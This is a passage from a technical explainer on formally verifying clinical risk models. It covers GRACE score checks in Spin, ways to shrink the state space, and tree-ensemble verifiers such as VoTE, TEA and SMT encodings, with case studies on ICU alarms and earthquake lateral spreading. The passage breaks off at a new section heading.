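A tree ensemble uses a measurement only by comparing it with thresholds. If the trees compare each of the four numerical GRACE inputs with 50 different thresholds, they divide each range into 51 intervals. The Killip class and the yes/no inputs have 32 possible combinations, so there are 51⁴ × 32, or about 216 million, groups of patients. Everyone in the same group gets the same prediction, whether the model has 100 trees or 10,000.

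A ReLU network also divides patients into groups, called linear regions. Within each region every ReLU stays either on or off, so the network is just a weighted sum and easy to check. The maximum number of regions depends strongly on the number of numerical inputs. A network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs has at most:

- 101 regions with one numerical input
- 5,051 with two
- about 4.1 million with four
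- about 4 × 10¹⁹ with 18

With the GRACE inputs, such a network has at most 4.1 million regions for each of the 32 combinations of Killip class and yes/no inputs, or about 131 million regions overall. That is close to the number of states in the GRACE search, but the regions cover every possible value of the four measurements, including fractions. A second hidden layer of the same size could square the number of regions for each combination and raise the total to about 5 × 10¹⁴.

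*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that going through the regions one by one is close to the best possible method in the worst case, assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Under that assumption, when the number of layers is fixed, every method's worst-case running time has the number of inputs in the exponent. The paper also shows that having few inputs does not help if the number of layers can grow without limit. A shallow network with four measurements is therefore a much better candidate for global verification than a deep one with 18.

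The hardness results also affect how to interpret a long run. A search may, by luck, find a counterexample within seconds, but to prove that none exists, the solver has to work through all the groups unless it finds a shortcut. A day-long run without a counterexample therefore does not show that the model is probably safe.

Model size does not reliably predict a solver's running time either, as the two ensembles of 1,000 trees show. A developer could learn more by timing checks on the first 10 trees of an ensemble, then the first 20, 40 and 80. If the time roughly doubles at each step, checking the full model is probably feasible. If it increases tenfold each time, a check that takes one minute for 80 trees would take about a week for 1,280.

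## Making the check smaller without losing the guarantee

Nearly all of the 125 million states in the GRACE search were unnecessary. The easiest ways to avoid them take a few minutes of work with the point table, while others need a different tool or weaken the guarantee.

### One value per band

The point table in *Machine learning models' assessment* gives 7 points to every heart rate from 70 to 89, so checking both 70 and 80 adds nothing. Checking one value per band is enough, and it also covers fractional rates such as 74.5, which a whole-number grid would miss.

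The bands have to take account of the rule as well as the score. Cut each input's range at every number with which the program or the rule compares it. Two patients who share a band on every input then take the same branches and get the same label, and the rule treats them alike. A grid therefore proves the rule for all real values if it meets one condition:

every combination of bands contains at least one tested patient

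The first GRACE rule starts at age 90, so the table's top age band needs an extra cut there. Martins tried every combination of the listed values, so the grid meets the condition if each band contains at least one of them:

| Input | Bands | Values tried | Fewest values in any band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Systolic pressure | 7 | 21 | 2 |
| Heart rate | 6 | 23 | 2 |
| Creatinine | 7 | 41 | 1 |

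Steps of 10 barely pass on this table, because the top creatinine band contains only one value, 4.0, and copying the table's "> 4" literally would exclude it.

Fractions and mistyped cut-offs can also break the condition. The sample code ends one age band with `age <= 49` and starts the next with `age >= 50`. If the hospital's software calculates a patient's age from the date of birth as 49.5, the patient falls between the two bands and gets no points for age, and the grid contains no such patient. The cut-offs should therefore come from the program itself. A script can collect every number used in a comparison, then try each one and a value between each neighbouring pair.

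If the bands are right, checking one value from each reduces the number of patients from 5.7 million to 7 × 7 × 6 × 7 × 4 × 2³ = 65,856. At 22 states per patient, Spin would finish in about a second.

In some versions of GRACE, the points vary within a band. *Methods and formulas used to calculate the GRACE Risk Scores* (2010), from the Center for Outcomes Research at the University of Massachusetts Medical School, gives the registry's own scoring code, which interpolates linearly between the cut-offs. In its score for death in hospital, a 50-year-old gets 33 points for age and a 59-year-old gets about 48. The lowest and highest point values in each band are therefore at its ends, so a check of a rule such as "these patients are high risk" has to test both ends.

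### Adding up the lowest points

An even larger saving, already used to recompute the GRACE rules by hand, is possible because each input adds its own points. Call a group of patients a box if it results from limiting each input separately, as in "aged 90 or over, Killip class III or IV, anything else". Within a box, the choice of one input never restricts another, so:

lowest score in the box = lowest points for input 1 + ... + lowest points for input 8

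If this sum reaches the threshold, everyone in the box is high risk. If it doesn't, the values that gave the lowest points form a counterexample. For a rule that ends in "low risk", the check sums the highest points instead.

For the first GRACE rule, a program has to read 29 entries of the banded table: one for age, two for Killip class, seven for blood pressure, six for heart rate, seven for creatinine and two for each yes/no input. The second rule takes 32. These 61 look-ups replace checking both rules on 5.7 million patients.

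Both rules fail on that table, which left it unclear why they passed in Coimbra. The Center for Outcomes Research lists different points for death or heart attack in hospital, and with those the result changes:

| Input | Rule 1, lowest points | Rule 2, lowest points |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 90 or over: 80 | 50: 27 |
| Killip class | III: 67 | I: 0 |
| Raised cardiac markers | No: 0 | Yes: 54 |
| ST-segment deviation | No: 0 | Yes: 67 |
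| Cardiac arrest | No: 0 | No: 0 |
| Blood pressure, heart rate, creatinine | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum** | **147** | **148** |

Both sums are above the threshold of 145, so both rules hold. Martins probably used points close to these. The sample code also gives 80 points for ages 90 and over. A patient with the Coimbra group's average age, heart rate, pressure and creatinine has about 86 points, and ST deviation alone raises this to 153. Since 53% of the patients had ST deviation, a threshold of 145 should label roughly half of them high risk, as the GRACE program in the thesis did. The match is not exact, because the age points differ slightly and Martins uses a six-month outcome, which has a separate score in the registry. The match also does not show that Spin tested the rules, only that a correct test would probably have passed.

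The same method works for a logistic regression, because the probability rises with the weighted sum. In the registry's formula for death in hospital, a 90-year-old in Killip class III has the lowest risk at a heart rate of 30, a systolic pressure of 250 and a creatinine of 0, with no other risk factors. The sum is −4.78 and the risk is 0.8%. This is the exact minimum over all real values in Martins's ranges, and it can be found without a grid.

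Rules that compare two patients benefit most. If two patients differ only in heart rate, all their other points cancel, so a monotonicity check needs only the heart-rate points. In the registry's code for death within six months, this check finds a fault. The points rise by 0.3 per beat from 22 at a rate of 150, so a patient with a rate of 199 gets 36.7, but at 200 the points drop to 34. A slope of 0.24 would have removed the drop. The error is too small to matter for most patients, but it breaks the rule that a faster heart never lowers the score. A grid with steps of 10 would miss it, because rates of 190 and 200 both get 34 points.

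Run-time checks can also be made smaller. For each patient, Martins had Spin search all neighbours within 4 years of age, 5 heartbeats per minute, 3 mmHg and 0.1 mg/dl of creatinine. Each search covered 2,079 combinations and took about 61,000 states on average. Finding the lowest and highest points for each input separately gives the same answer with 30 look-ups.

### Where the shortcut stops working

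The shortcut needs each input's points to be independent of the other inputs. Suppose a score gives 10 points for age 70 or over, 4 for ST deviation and 4 for raised markers, but subtracts 6 if a patient has both ST deviation and raised markers, because the two overlap. Patients with 9 or more points are high risk. The possible sums for a patient aged 70 or over are:

| | No ST deviation | ST deviation |
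|---|---|---|
| Markers normal | 10 | 14 |
| Markers raised | 14 | 12 |

Everyone in the table is high risk, but adding the lowest value of each term gives 10 + 0 + 0 − 6 = 4, which suggests a violation. No patient has this score, because the two zeros require both findings to be absent and the −6 requires both to be present.

The method is still sound, because the true score can never be lower than the sum of the terms' lowest values, but it is no longer complete and may raise false alarms. The same happens when conditions on D link the inputs, for example by requiring a tumour size above zero for every patient with cancer.

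Treating ST deviation and markers as a single input with four values restores the exact answer. This works for small groups of interacting inputs, but ten interacting yes/no inputs need a table with 1,024 entries, and thirty need more than a billion. In a tree ensemble any input can interact with any other, so the table can grow to include every combination of input values.

GRACE has no interactions, so the work of checking it came entirely from the encoding. The factor of about 50,000 between GRACE and PURSUIT reflects how many input values Martins listed, not how hard the questions were.

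### Forgetting inputs and splitting the range

A hospital can keep using Spin and still avoid most of the computation. The search for missing labels doesn't need to try combinations of inputs, because whether an `if` block gets stuck depends only on its own input. Checking the eight inputs one at a time means testing 104 values on Martins's grid instead of 5.7 million combinations.

For the other checks, the program can forget each input once it has added the points:

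```
select(heart_rate : 30 .. 250);
if
/* add the points for heart rate */
fi;
heart_rate = 0
```

Patients with the same sum so far then share a state. The sums on the banded table never exceed 383, so there are at most 384 possible sums at each stage. Even when age, pressure and heart rate are recorded as whole numbers and creatinine in tenths, the eight inputs have 554 values in total. The search therefore covers at most 384 × 554, or about 213,000, pairs of a running sum and a next value. If a rule uses both age and Killip class, the program needs one extra yes/no variable to record whether the patient has met the rule's condition. Replaying a counterexample still shows which values led to it.

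An input that cannot affect the rule can be removed. If the rule ends in "high risk", an input that can only add points can be fixed at its lowest value. For the first GRACE rule, this removes ST deviation, cardiac markers and cardiac arrest from the search, making it eight times smaller. Fixing an input at a typical value, such as a creatinine of 1.0, is unsafe because the proof would then cover only patients with that value.

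When the combinations are necessary, splitting the range reduces the memory needed. A rule holds for all of D if it holds for each part and the parts together cover D. The finer GRACE grid, with 46 billion patients, would need about 74 TB in one run. Splitting it by age, Killip class and the three yes/no inputs gives 2,592 runs of about 29 GB and four and a half minutes each. A single computer with 32 GB would still need eight days, but sixteen in parallel would finish in half a day. Verifiers for neural networks also split input ranges, mainly to get more precise bounds.

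### Building only the states that can occur

Some systems have many conceivable states that never arise in use, so a check can skip them. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, applied this idea to a program that chooses treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every few hours the program, called a policy, picks one of 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The patient model, built from about 17,000 intensive-care records, groups patients' conditions into 717 states and gives the probability of moving from one to another after each treatment.

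The tool, COOL-MC, starts at admission and runs the policy to get a treatment. It adds only the states that can follow that treatment, then repeats the step for each new state. The model checker Storm computes exact probabilities on the resulting model.

In this case the number of states did not fall, because patients treated by the policy can still reach all 717. The number of transitions fell from 112,821 to 35,045, since the tool ignores the 24 treatments the policy rejects in each state. The policy's survival probability was 87.5%, the highest any policy can achieve in this model, while the lowest is 63.3%. Gross also found that the previous four hours' fluid dose was the most influential input in 93.4% of states, so the policy may largely be continuing earlier treatment instead of responding to the patient's condition.

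The model is small because an earlier step replaced 47 measurements with a single state number. Writing all 47 into the model produced files of several gigabytes, and model checkers ran out of memory before they could load them. COOL-MC attaches labels such as "high organ-failure score" to the numbered states afterwards, so rules can still refer to clinical conditions.

This grouping loses information, as Gross acknowledges. GRACE bands are exact because the score treats everyone in a band alike, but the sepsis groups contain patients who are only similar. The policy receives only each group's average measurements. It might choose a different treatment if given a real patient's own values, and the computed survival probability would not cover that choice.

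For a risk score, building only reachable states saves nothing. Spin already does so, and every combination of inputs in the range is reachable.

### Spin's memory options

Spin has several options for saving memory, most of which the user selects when compiling the search program. They were designed mainly for systems with many parts running side by side, so some are of little use for checking a risk score.

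State compression stores the same states in less memory without changing the guarantee. With `-DCOLLAPSE`, Spin stores each distinct set of variable values for a part of the system once, numbers it, and records each state as a short list of these numbers. This works well when the same parts recur in different combinations, but the GRACE program has only one process and keeps its inputs together, so there is little to share. `-DMA` stores the whole set of states as a compact graph that merges common beginnings and endings. A regular grid should compress well this way, although the search becomes slower.

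Partial-order reduction avoids trying different orders of steps that don't affect each other. If two independent processes each take ten steps, the steps can interleave in 184,756 ways, all with the same result, and Spin may need to follow only one. Spin applies the reduction by default, and the guarantee still holds for the rules the reduction supports. A score that runs as a single process has only one order, but the reduction would matter if the check also included a laboratory system and an entry form sending values at the same time.

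Bitstate hashing, selected with `-DBITSTATE`, saves far more memory but gives up the full guarantee. For each state, Spin calculates a few positions (typically three) in a large table of bits and sets those bits to 1, rather than storing the state itself. If all of those bits are already 1, Spin assumes it has visited the state before and does not search further from it.

Different states can share positions, so the assumption is sometimes wrong. With 16 bits of table per state, the GRACE search would need 250 MB instead of 9.2 GB, but would be expected to skip well over 100,000 of its 125 million states. Any counterexample it found would be genuine, but finding none would not prove the model correct. The option is useful for quickly finding faults in a model too large to search completely, and the verification file should record its use.

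### Decision diagrams

A decision diagram represents a whole set of patients without listing them. Like a decision tree, it tests one input after another, but it merges branches that are identical from that point on. After three GRACE inputs, only the sum so far matters, so all patients with 60 points share one node. At most 384 sums are possible before each of the eight inputs, so the whole score fits into about 3,000 nodes. Finding a low-risk patient in Killip class III then means following paths through this graph.

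Symbolic model checkers usually work with binary decision diagrams, which use only yes/no questions, so representing a number takes several questions. Martins names symbolic checkers as a possible replacement for Spin in future work.

The order of the questions can determine whether the method works. Suppose a rule checks whether two patients agree on 20 yes/no inputs. If the diagram tests all 20 inputs for the first patient before any for the second, it needs a separate node for every possible set of answers, which is more than a million nodes. If it alternates between the patients, each pair of answers is compared immediately and the diagram needs only about 60. Tools try to find a good order automatically, but for some functions every order gives a huge diagram.

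Bounded model checking, another symbolic approach, turns all runs up to a fixed length into one logical formula for a solver. Urban and Miné warn that it cannot prove the absence of errors in general, since a fault may appear only in a longer run. But a point score always stops after a fixed number of steps, so a large enough limit covers every run and makes the proof complete. Tools such as CBMC also read C code directly, which avoids the translation into Promela.

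### Abstraction with refinement

Abstraction replaces the model with a simpler one that allows everything the original can do, and possibly more. If the simpler model satisfies a rule, so does the original. If the simpler model breaks the rule, the counterexample may be a false alarm, so the tool tests it on the original. If it is a false alarm, the tool adds just enough detail to the simpler model to exclude that counterexample, then checks again. Urban and Miné call this counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, and report that Microsoft used it successfully on Windows device drivers.

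The score with overlapping findings shows how this works. The rule is that everyone aged 70 or over has at least 9 points.

1. With ST deviation and markers both left open, the sum lies between 10 + 0 + 0 − 6 = 4 and 10 + 4 + 4 − 0 = 18. The value 4 raises an alarm, but no patient has that score.
2. The tool splits the patients by ST deviation. Without it, the sum lies between 10 and 14, so this half passes. With it, the bounds are 8 and 18, which raises another false alarm.
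3. The tool splits only the second half, by markers. The sums are now exactly 14 and 12, and the rule holds.

The proof uses three groups instead of the four possible combinations. The reduction is larger when most inputs don't affect the rule. With the registry's points for death or heart attack in hospital, the first GRACE rule can be proved without splitting into cases, because age and Killip class alone supply 147 points and no other input can subtract from the total.

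The number of splits a check needs depends on the model and the rule, and is hard to predict. For a banded score, this refinement must end, because at worst it reaches every combination of bands. Urban and Miné note that refinement sometimes never finishes for programs without such a limit.

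## Verifying decision trees and tree ensembles

A single decision tree is easy to verify because each leaf covers a box, meaning one range for every input, and gives everyone in that box the same output. To check an if-then rule, a program goes through the leaves and skips any whose box contains no patient who meets the rule's condition. If one of the remaining leaves has the wrong output, every patient in its box who meets the condition is a counterexample. A tree with at most ten splits on any path has at most 1,024 leaves, so the check takes a fraction of a second. Much larger trees are still manageable. Gisolfi checked one that reproduced a large table of aircraft manoeuvres, and each rule took between 4 and 283 seconds. For nearly all rules, the time grew in proportion to the number of nodes.

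In an ensemble, every patient ends up in one leaf of each tree, and the output depends on the whole combination of leaves.

### Counting the combinations in a small forest

The toy forest below has three trees. Each tree votes "high" or "low", and a patient with at least two high votes is high risk.

```
Tree 1                     Tree 2                     Tree 3
ST deviation?              ST deviation?              Killip III or IV?
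  yes -> high                yes: markers raised?       yes -> high
  no:  aged 75 or over?           yes -> high           no  -> low
       yes -> high                no  -> low
       no  -> low            no:  aged 65 or over?
                                  yes -> high
                                  no  -> low
```

The trees have 3, 4 and 2 leaves, which gives 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 conceivable combinations. Most of them contain no patient. Nobody can be in the "ST deviation" leaf of Tree 1 and a "no ST deviation" leaf of Tree 2, for example. Only five of the twelve combinations for Trees 1 and 2 are possible:

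| Patients | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | High votes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST deviation, markers raised | high | high | 2 |
| ST deviation, markers normal | high | low | 1 |
| No ST deviation, under 65 | low | low | 0 |
| No ST deviation, 65 to 74 | low | high | 1 |
| No ST deviation, 75 or over | high | high | 2 |

Tree 3 uses an input that the other two ignore, so it doubles the number to ten.

Suppose the rule is that patients aged 65 or over in Killip class III or IV are high risk. Tree 3 gives them one high vote, and every row that can apply to them adds at least one more, so the rule holds. Trees 1 and 2 can each vote "low" for such patients, but never both for the same patient. Taking the worst leaf of each tree separately would miss this, count only one high vote, and wrongly report a violation.

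An ensemble of B trees of depth d can have up to 2^(dB) combinations of leaves, one from each tree. For 25 trees of depth 10, that is about 10⁷⁵. How many of these can occur depends largely on how often the trees test the same inputs. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani counted the possible combinations for two sets of random forests in *Formal Verification of Random Forests in Safety-Critical Applications*. With six inputs, growth slowed as they added trees. With 784 inputs, the pixels of a small image, growth showed no sign of slowing, and they stopped the count for a forest of only five trees after 72 hours. A clinical model with eight or ten inputs is much closer to the six-input case.

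### VoTE: cutting boxes and dropping the empty ones

The same two researchers, at the aircraft maker Saab and Linköping University, developed this count into a tool called VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles). As Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) explain in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, it works on both random forests and gradient-boosted trees. The search goes as follows:

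1. Start with the box of all patients to check and a sum of zero.
2. Follow a path down the first tree, cutting the box at each question. If nothing is left of the box, abandon the path.
3. At the leaf, add its value to the sum and take the smaller box to the next tree.
4. After the last tree, everyone left in the box has the same output. If it breaks the rule, report the box as a counterexample. Otherwise, return to the last choice and take the other branch.

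For the toy rule, the first box contains patients aged 65 or over in Killip class III or IV. Taking the "ST deviation" branch of Tree 1 rules out half of Tree 2. Four boxes reach the end of the search, with 3, 2, 2 and 3 "high" votes, so the rule holds.

At each question, VoTE first explores the piece of the box that contains fewer points, because that piece is more likely to become empty soon. On random forests with six inputs, this made the search 1.3 to 2.5 times faster than always starting with the same side.

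*Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2021) describes a later version that avoids many of the cuts. It first calculates lower and upper bounds on the output for the current box. If these bounds settle the question, it stops there. If not, it splits the box along the leaves of one more tree and tries again. This is the abstraction with refinement described earlier.

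In the toy forest, the bounds for the whole box are one and three high votes, which settles nothing. Splitting by Tree 1 gives three boxes:

- ST deviation: two or three high votes
- No ST deviation, aged 65 to 74: two
- No ST deviation, aged 75 or over: three

All three pass, so VoTE doesn't have to split by Trees 2 and 3. The method is still complete, because at worst it splits by every tree and computes exact outputs.

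### The Tree Ensemble Accreditor: voting trees as a SAT problem

Gisolfi's Tree Ensemble Accreditor (TEA) turns the forest into a four-part formula of true/false variables and passes it to a SAT solver, without using boxes.

Each comparison with a cut-off, such as "under 65" or "under 75", becomes a variable in the formula. The formula also includes the rule that anyone under 65 is under 75. The solver then needs only the order of the cut-offs, not their numerical values.

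A leaf is active exactly when all the conditions on its path are true, and the active leaf determines its tree's vote.

Further variables count the votes. Each stands for a statement such as "at least two of the first three trees vote high", which is true if the first two trees both vote high, or if at least one of them does and the third tree does too. Adding one tree at a time in this way gives the total. The number of counting variables grows with the square of the number of trees, from 5,050 per label for 100 trees to about 500,000 for 1,000.

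The last part describes a patient who violates the rule. For the toy forest, this patient is 65 or over, is in Killip class III or IV, and gets at most one high vote.

A solver can work backwards from the votes. Tree 3 votes "high", so Trees 1 and 2 must both vote "low". Tree 1 does so only for patients under 75 without ST deviation. Without ST deviation, Tree 2 votes "low" only for patients under 65, but this patient is at least 65. The formula therefore has no solution, so the rule holds, and the solver has shown this without listing the combinations. Modern SAT solvers also store the cause of each contradiction as an extra condition, which can rule out large parts of the remaining search.

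If the rule started at age 60, the solver would find a counterexample with no ST deviation, age 60 to 64, and Killip class III or IV. Because the variables are comparisons, the counterexample covers all patients who meet these conditions rather than a single patient.

TEA requires every tree to have one equal vote, but many forests don't work this way. The widely used Python library scikit-learn averages the percentages in the leaves. If three trees give risks of 40%, 40% and 90% and the cut-off is 50%, the majority vote is "low", but the average is 57%, which is "high". A proof for the voting version would therefore not apply to the averaging one. XGBoost models add up arbitrary positive and negative numbers, so they also need a tool that can do arithmetic.

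### SMT: trees as nested if-then-else terms

An SMT solver can take the numbers in the leaves directly. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, writes each tree as a nested if-then-else term and adds the terms up. The toy forest becomes:

```
tree1 = if ST then 1 else (if age >= 75 then 1 else 0)
tree2 = if ST then (if markers then 1 else 0)
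              else (if age >= 65 then 1 else 0)
tree3 = if killip >= 3 then 1 else 0

find a patient with
  age >= 65,  killip >= 3,  tree1 + tree2 + tree3 < 2
```

In a gradient-boosted model, the leaves hold values such as 0.31 and −0.12 instead of ones and zeros. XGBoost stores a starting value separately from the trees, and omitting it shifts every prediction. Kumar ran each counterexample through the original model to catch mistakes like this.

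Sato, Kuruma and colleagues described an earlier version of the method in *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model* (2019). It wrote each path as a separate if-then condition, which has the same meaning. Their program also searches beyond the first counterexample. It enlarges a box around that counterexample, one input variable at a time, as long as the solver finds more violations in the next strip. It then excludes the box and looks for counterexamples elsewhere. A filter in front of the model can send cases that fall inside the finished boxes to other software or, in a hospital, to a doctor. Because the boxes also contain some inputs for which the model obeys the rule, the filter holds back more cases than necessary.

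A direct check of monotonicity needs two copies of the ensemble. Kumar avoids the second copy by checking the trees separately. If no single tree's output falls when the input rises, the sum can't fall either. For a model of 100 trees that obeyed its monotonicity rule, the separate checks took 0.6 seconds in total, compared with 480 seconds for the direct check.

The shortcut is conclusive only if every tree passes. In the toy forest, adding ST deviation for a 70-year-old with normal markers switches Tree 2 from "high" to "low" and Tree 1 from "low" to "high", so the number of "high" votes stays the same. But for an 80-year-old with normal markers in Killip class I, Tree 1 votes "high" with or without ST deviation. Adding ST deviation then lowers the number of "high" votes from two to one and changes the forest's label from "high" to "low". This violates monotonicity even though the forest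 satisfies the if-then rule, and only a check of the whole forest can find the violation.

### Time and memory

The table shows how long VoTE and TEA took to check the same kind of local rule on six-input models that predict whether two vehicles will collide. The rule required the label to stay the same when every input changed by up to 5% of its scale. Each figure is the total time for all 3,000 test cases.

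| Trees | Depth | VoTE, random forest | VoTE, gradient boosting | TEA, voting forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | – | 1 s | 4 s |
| 25 | 5 | – | 2 s | 4 s |
| 20 | 10 | 56 s | 26 s | 53 s |
| 25 | 10 | 286 s | 69 s | 133 s |
| 20 | 15 | 273 s | 222 s | 502 s |
| 25 | 15 | 1,651 s | 511 s | 1,145 s |
| 20 | 20 | 367 s | – | 965 s |
| 25 | 20 | 2,520 s | – | 1,950 s |

Gisolfi trained new forests and compared TEA's times on them with VoTE's published times, so a twofold difference between the tools means little. Growth within each column is more informative. Going from 20 to 25 trees made VoTE five to seven times slower on random forests, but TEA only about twice as slow.

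Verification time depends on more than the number of trees and their maximum depth. When Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani added noisy copies of the training data, the largest forest took almost 15 hours to check instead of 42 minutes. It had the same number of trees and maximum depth, but more of its branches reached that depth.

Local checks can be practical even on models with many inputs. In a study of radiation scanners at US ports of entry, Gisolfi ran over a million local checks on a model with more than 300 inputs. The checks took two and a half hours on 88 processors. Solving took a few thousandths of a second per check on average, while building the formula took about half a second.

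The tools rank differently when a model has 784 inputs. Gisolfi found that TEA could check images in which every pixel may change slightly, which the first version of VoTE could not do. TEA took about two and a half hours to check 10,500 images on a forest of 25 trees of depth 10. The 2021 version of VoTE, which calculates bounds before splitting, took 21 seconds on a forest of the same size trained on the same kind of images. The forests and computers differed, but these differences are unlikely to explain a 400-fold gap.

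VoTE also needs little memory, because it keeps only the current box and its position in each tree. For a forest of 75 trees of depth 5, it used 68 MB, whereas a rival tool, Silva, used 51 GB. Spin used 9 GB for the GRACE table. With a limit of one minute per image, VoTE left 84 images undecided, and these took almost two thirds of the total 7,860 seconds. Running on 32 processor cores cut the total to 296 seconds.

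Global if-then rules can be faster to check than these totals suggest. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani trained ensembles of 200 trees of depth 10 to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, then checked ten rules. Most rules took about a second to check per model, and the slowest took about ten minutes. Although the researchers had removed every violation from the training data and all the models were more than 95% accurate, VoTE found violations of four rules.

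Global robustness is much harder to verify. On the vehicle forests, TEA usually found counterexamples in a reasonable time, but proving that none existed took nearly two weeks for the largest model.

### Six rules for alarms in critical care

Gisolfi also applied TEA to deciding whether a nurse can handle a bedside alarm or should call a doctor. The data came from intensive care and step-down units (one level below intensive care) at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. They included heart rate, breathing rate, blood oxygen and blood pressure.

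Medical experts graded each event from 1 (mild) to 4 (severe), and grades 3 and 4 counted as high severity. In Gisolfi's experience, experts disagree on about 30% of such events. Gisolfi trained one forest on a nurse's grades and another on a doctor's grades for the same events, instead of asking for a consensus. Each forest had ten trees with a maximum depth of 10 and at least ten training samples in every leaf.

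The two forests detected severe events about equally well overall, but the nurse's forest detected more of them at very low false-alarm rates. The doctor's forest was more likely to indicate that help was needed in less obvious cases.

Gisolfi then wrote six example rules, each requiring a high-severity alarm for patients in obvious danger. Both forests broke every rule over the full range, so the check covered only boxes around the 837 training samples. The formula therefore requires the patient to lie in at least one of the 837 boxes. Encoding this requirement naively could make the formula grow exponentially, but a standard technique that adds an extra variable for each box keeps the growth linear.

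Instead of retraining a forest that broke a rule, Gisolfi changed its alarm threshold. Suppose 12 of the 40 training samples in a leaf were severe, or 30%. With a threshold of 50% the leaf votes against an alarm, and with a threshold of 25% it votes for one. Lowering the threshold can only turn votes against an alarm into votes for one. A rule that holds at one threshold therefore holds at every lower one, and there is a highest safe threshold for each rule. Gisolfi looked for it among 50 values per forest:

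| Condition that must raise an alarm | Nurse, ±0.08 SD | Nurse, ±0.25 SD | Doctor, ±0.08 SD | Doctor, ±0.25 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood oxygen 75% or lower | 27% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Heart rate 20 or lower | 80% | 80% | 76% | 76% |
| Heart rate above 130 | 80% | 80% | 27% | 21% |
| Breathing rate above 30 | 37% | 18% | 2% | 2% |
| Blood oxygen 85% or lower and breathing rate above 30 | 50% | 18% | 2% | 2% |
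| Diastolic pressure above 100 and systolic above 150 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The column headings give the box size in standard deviations (SD) of each input. At a threshold of 0%, the rule holds only if every leaf votes for an alarm, whatever the patient's condition.

To satisfy several rules at once, a forest has to use the lowest of their thresholds. No useful threshold satisfies all six rules, because both forests satisfy the blood-pressure rule only at a threshold of zero. The nurse's forest satisfies the other five at a threshold of 27% in the small boxes and 14% in the larger ones. The doctor's forest can't satisfy the oxygen rule either, and satisfying the remaining four requires a threshold of 2%. At that level, a leaf votes for an alarm even if only one in 50 of its training samples was severe.

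Lowering the threshold causes more false alarms. At a threshold of 50%, the nurse's forest satisfies only two of the rules in the larger boxes. At 14% it satisfies three more, but every leaf whose vote changes held more mild events than severe ones in training. Gisolfi plots the safe thresholds on a curve of detected events against false alarms, so that clinicians can see how many false alarms each rule adds. They should choose the highest threshold that satisfies the rules they require, since going lower adds false alarms without guaranteeing any further rule.

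The rule about heart rates of 20 or lower probably passed vacuously, because Gisolfi's plot of the smaller boxes shows no heart rates that low. Such a rule passes at any threshold, which would explain why its limit is the highest in each column and doesn't change with the size of the boxes. The rule about heart rates above 130 is stronger evidence for the nurse's forest, because the plotted boxes include rates of 200 and above.

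The doctor's forest does much worse on that rule. Gisolfi suggests that some paths through its trees may never test heart rate, or that the doctor may consider a rate dangerous only at about 150 or above. The nurse may also have relied more on simple limits, while the doctor judged the patient's overall condition. If so, rules made of simple limits favour the nurse's forest, and passing them doesn't prove its alarms are better.

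### A current example with 100 trees

Kumar's March 2026 study concerns earthquakes, but its main model resembles a clinical one because it has few inputs and uses XGBoost. The model predicts lateral spreading, in which the ground slides sideways towards a river bank or other open edge. The data cover 7,291 sites in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake and include each site's groundwater depth, distance to the nearest open edge, slope and strength of shaking.

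Kumar checked four expert rules over nearly the whole range of the data:

- If the groundwater is deeper than 5 m, predict no spreading.
- Stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk.
- If the site is more than 2.5 km from an open edge and the shaking is weaker than 0.35 g, predict no spreading.
- The same, but only for almost flat ground.

An XGBoost model with 100 trees of depth 5 was 82.5% accurate and violated all four rules. The SMT solver Z3 found each counterexample in under a second. A version with a built-in monotonicity constraint satisfied the shaking rule but violated the other three.

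For the distance rule, the solver took 0.19 seconds to find a site 2.501 km from the edge with a predicted risk of 54%. Kumar also checked a grid of 1.6 billion evenly spaced sites, which took 184 seconds, but found nothing because the faulty region spanned only about 5 m of distance and fell between two grid points. A grid built from the model's cut-offs would have found it. But the trees contain up to 2,280 cut-offs, which can divide the four inputs into about 100 billion boxes. Checking one site per box at the same speed could take more than three hours.

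Only four of the training sites met the distance rule's condition, and none of them had spread. Ordinary testing could therefore provide little evidence about the model in this region, as with the cardiac arrests missing from the Coimbra data.

Kumar compared the results with SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction into contributions from each input. At one site with groundwater 5.65 m deep, the model predicted a 91% risk of spreading, which breaks the groundwater rule. SHAP accurately ranked groundwater as the least important of the four inputs to that prediction, but this ranking would have given an engineer no reason to suspect a fault.

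The other type of model, an explainable boosting machine, adds up one curve per input and one table per pair of inputs. It belongs to the same family as the model in which Caruana and colleagues found the asthma effect. Such a model is easier for people to read than 100 trees, but it was harder for the solver to check. Its curves and tables became about 26,000 terms, compared with 2,380 leaves for XGBoost, and checking the distance rule took 22 minutes.

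Kumar expects models with more inputs to need further simplification. He points to a 2026 method by Varshney and colleagues that handles ensembles of 800 trees. The method combines an SMT solver with mixed-integer linear programming, which is optimisation that allows both whole numbers and fractions. It checks whether changes to selected inputs can alter the prediction, and keeps the counterexamples close to the training data.

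A clinician can't tell from one counterexample whether a fault is rare or widespread. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) presents XCount, a tool that divides the input range into small regions and counts those in which a small change to chosen inputs can flip the label. XCount uses decision diagrams that store numbers and splits the count into smaller problems, which made it much faster than general-purpose counting programs. Hospitals would still have to compare the regions with their own records, because the number of faulty regions doesn't measure how many real patients fall within them.

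## Verifying neural networks trained on clinical data

A neural network adds up weighted measurements, so the boundary between "high risk" and "low risk" can run diagonally across the input range. Testing one patient per box is therefore not enough to prove a rule, as it is for a tree ensemble. In 2019, researchers put a clinical network into a model checker and listed individual cases, but state-space growth soon stopped them. Current tools calculate with whole ranges of inputs instead.

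### A leukaemia classifier in a model checker

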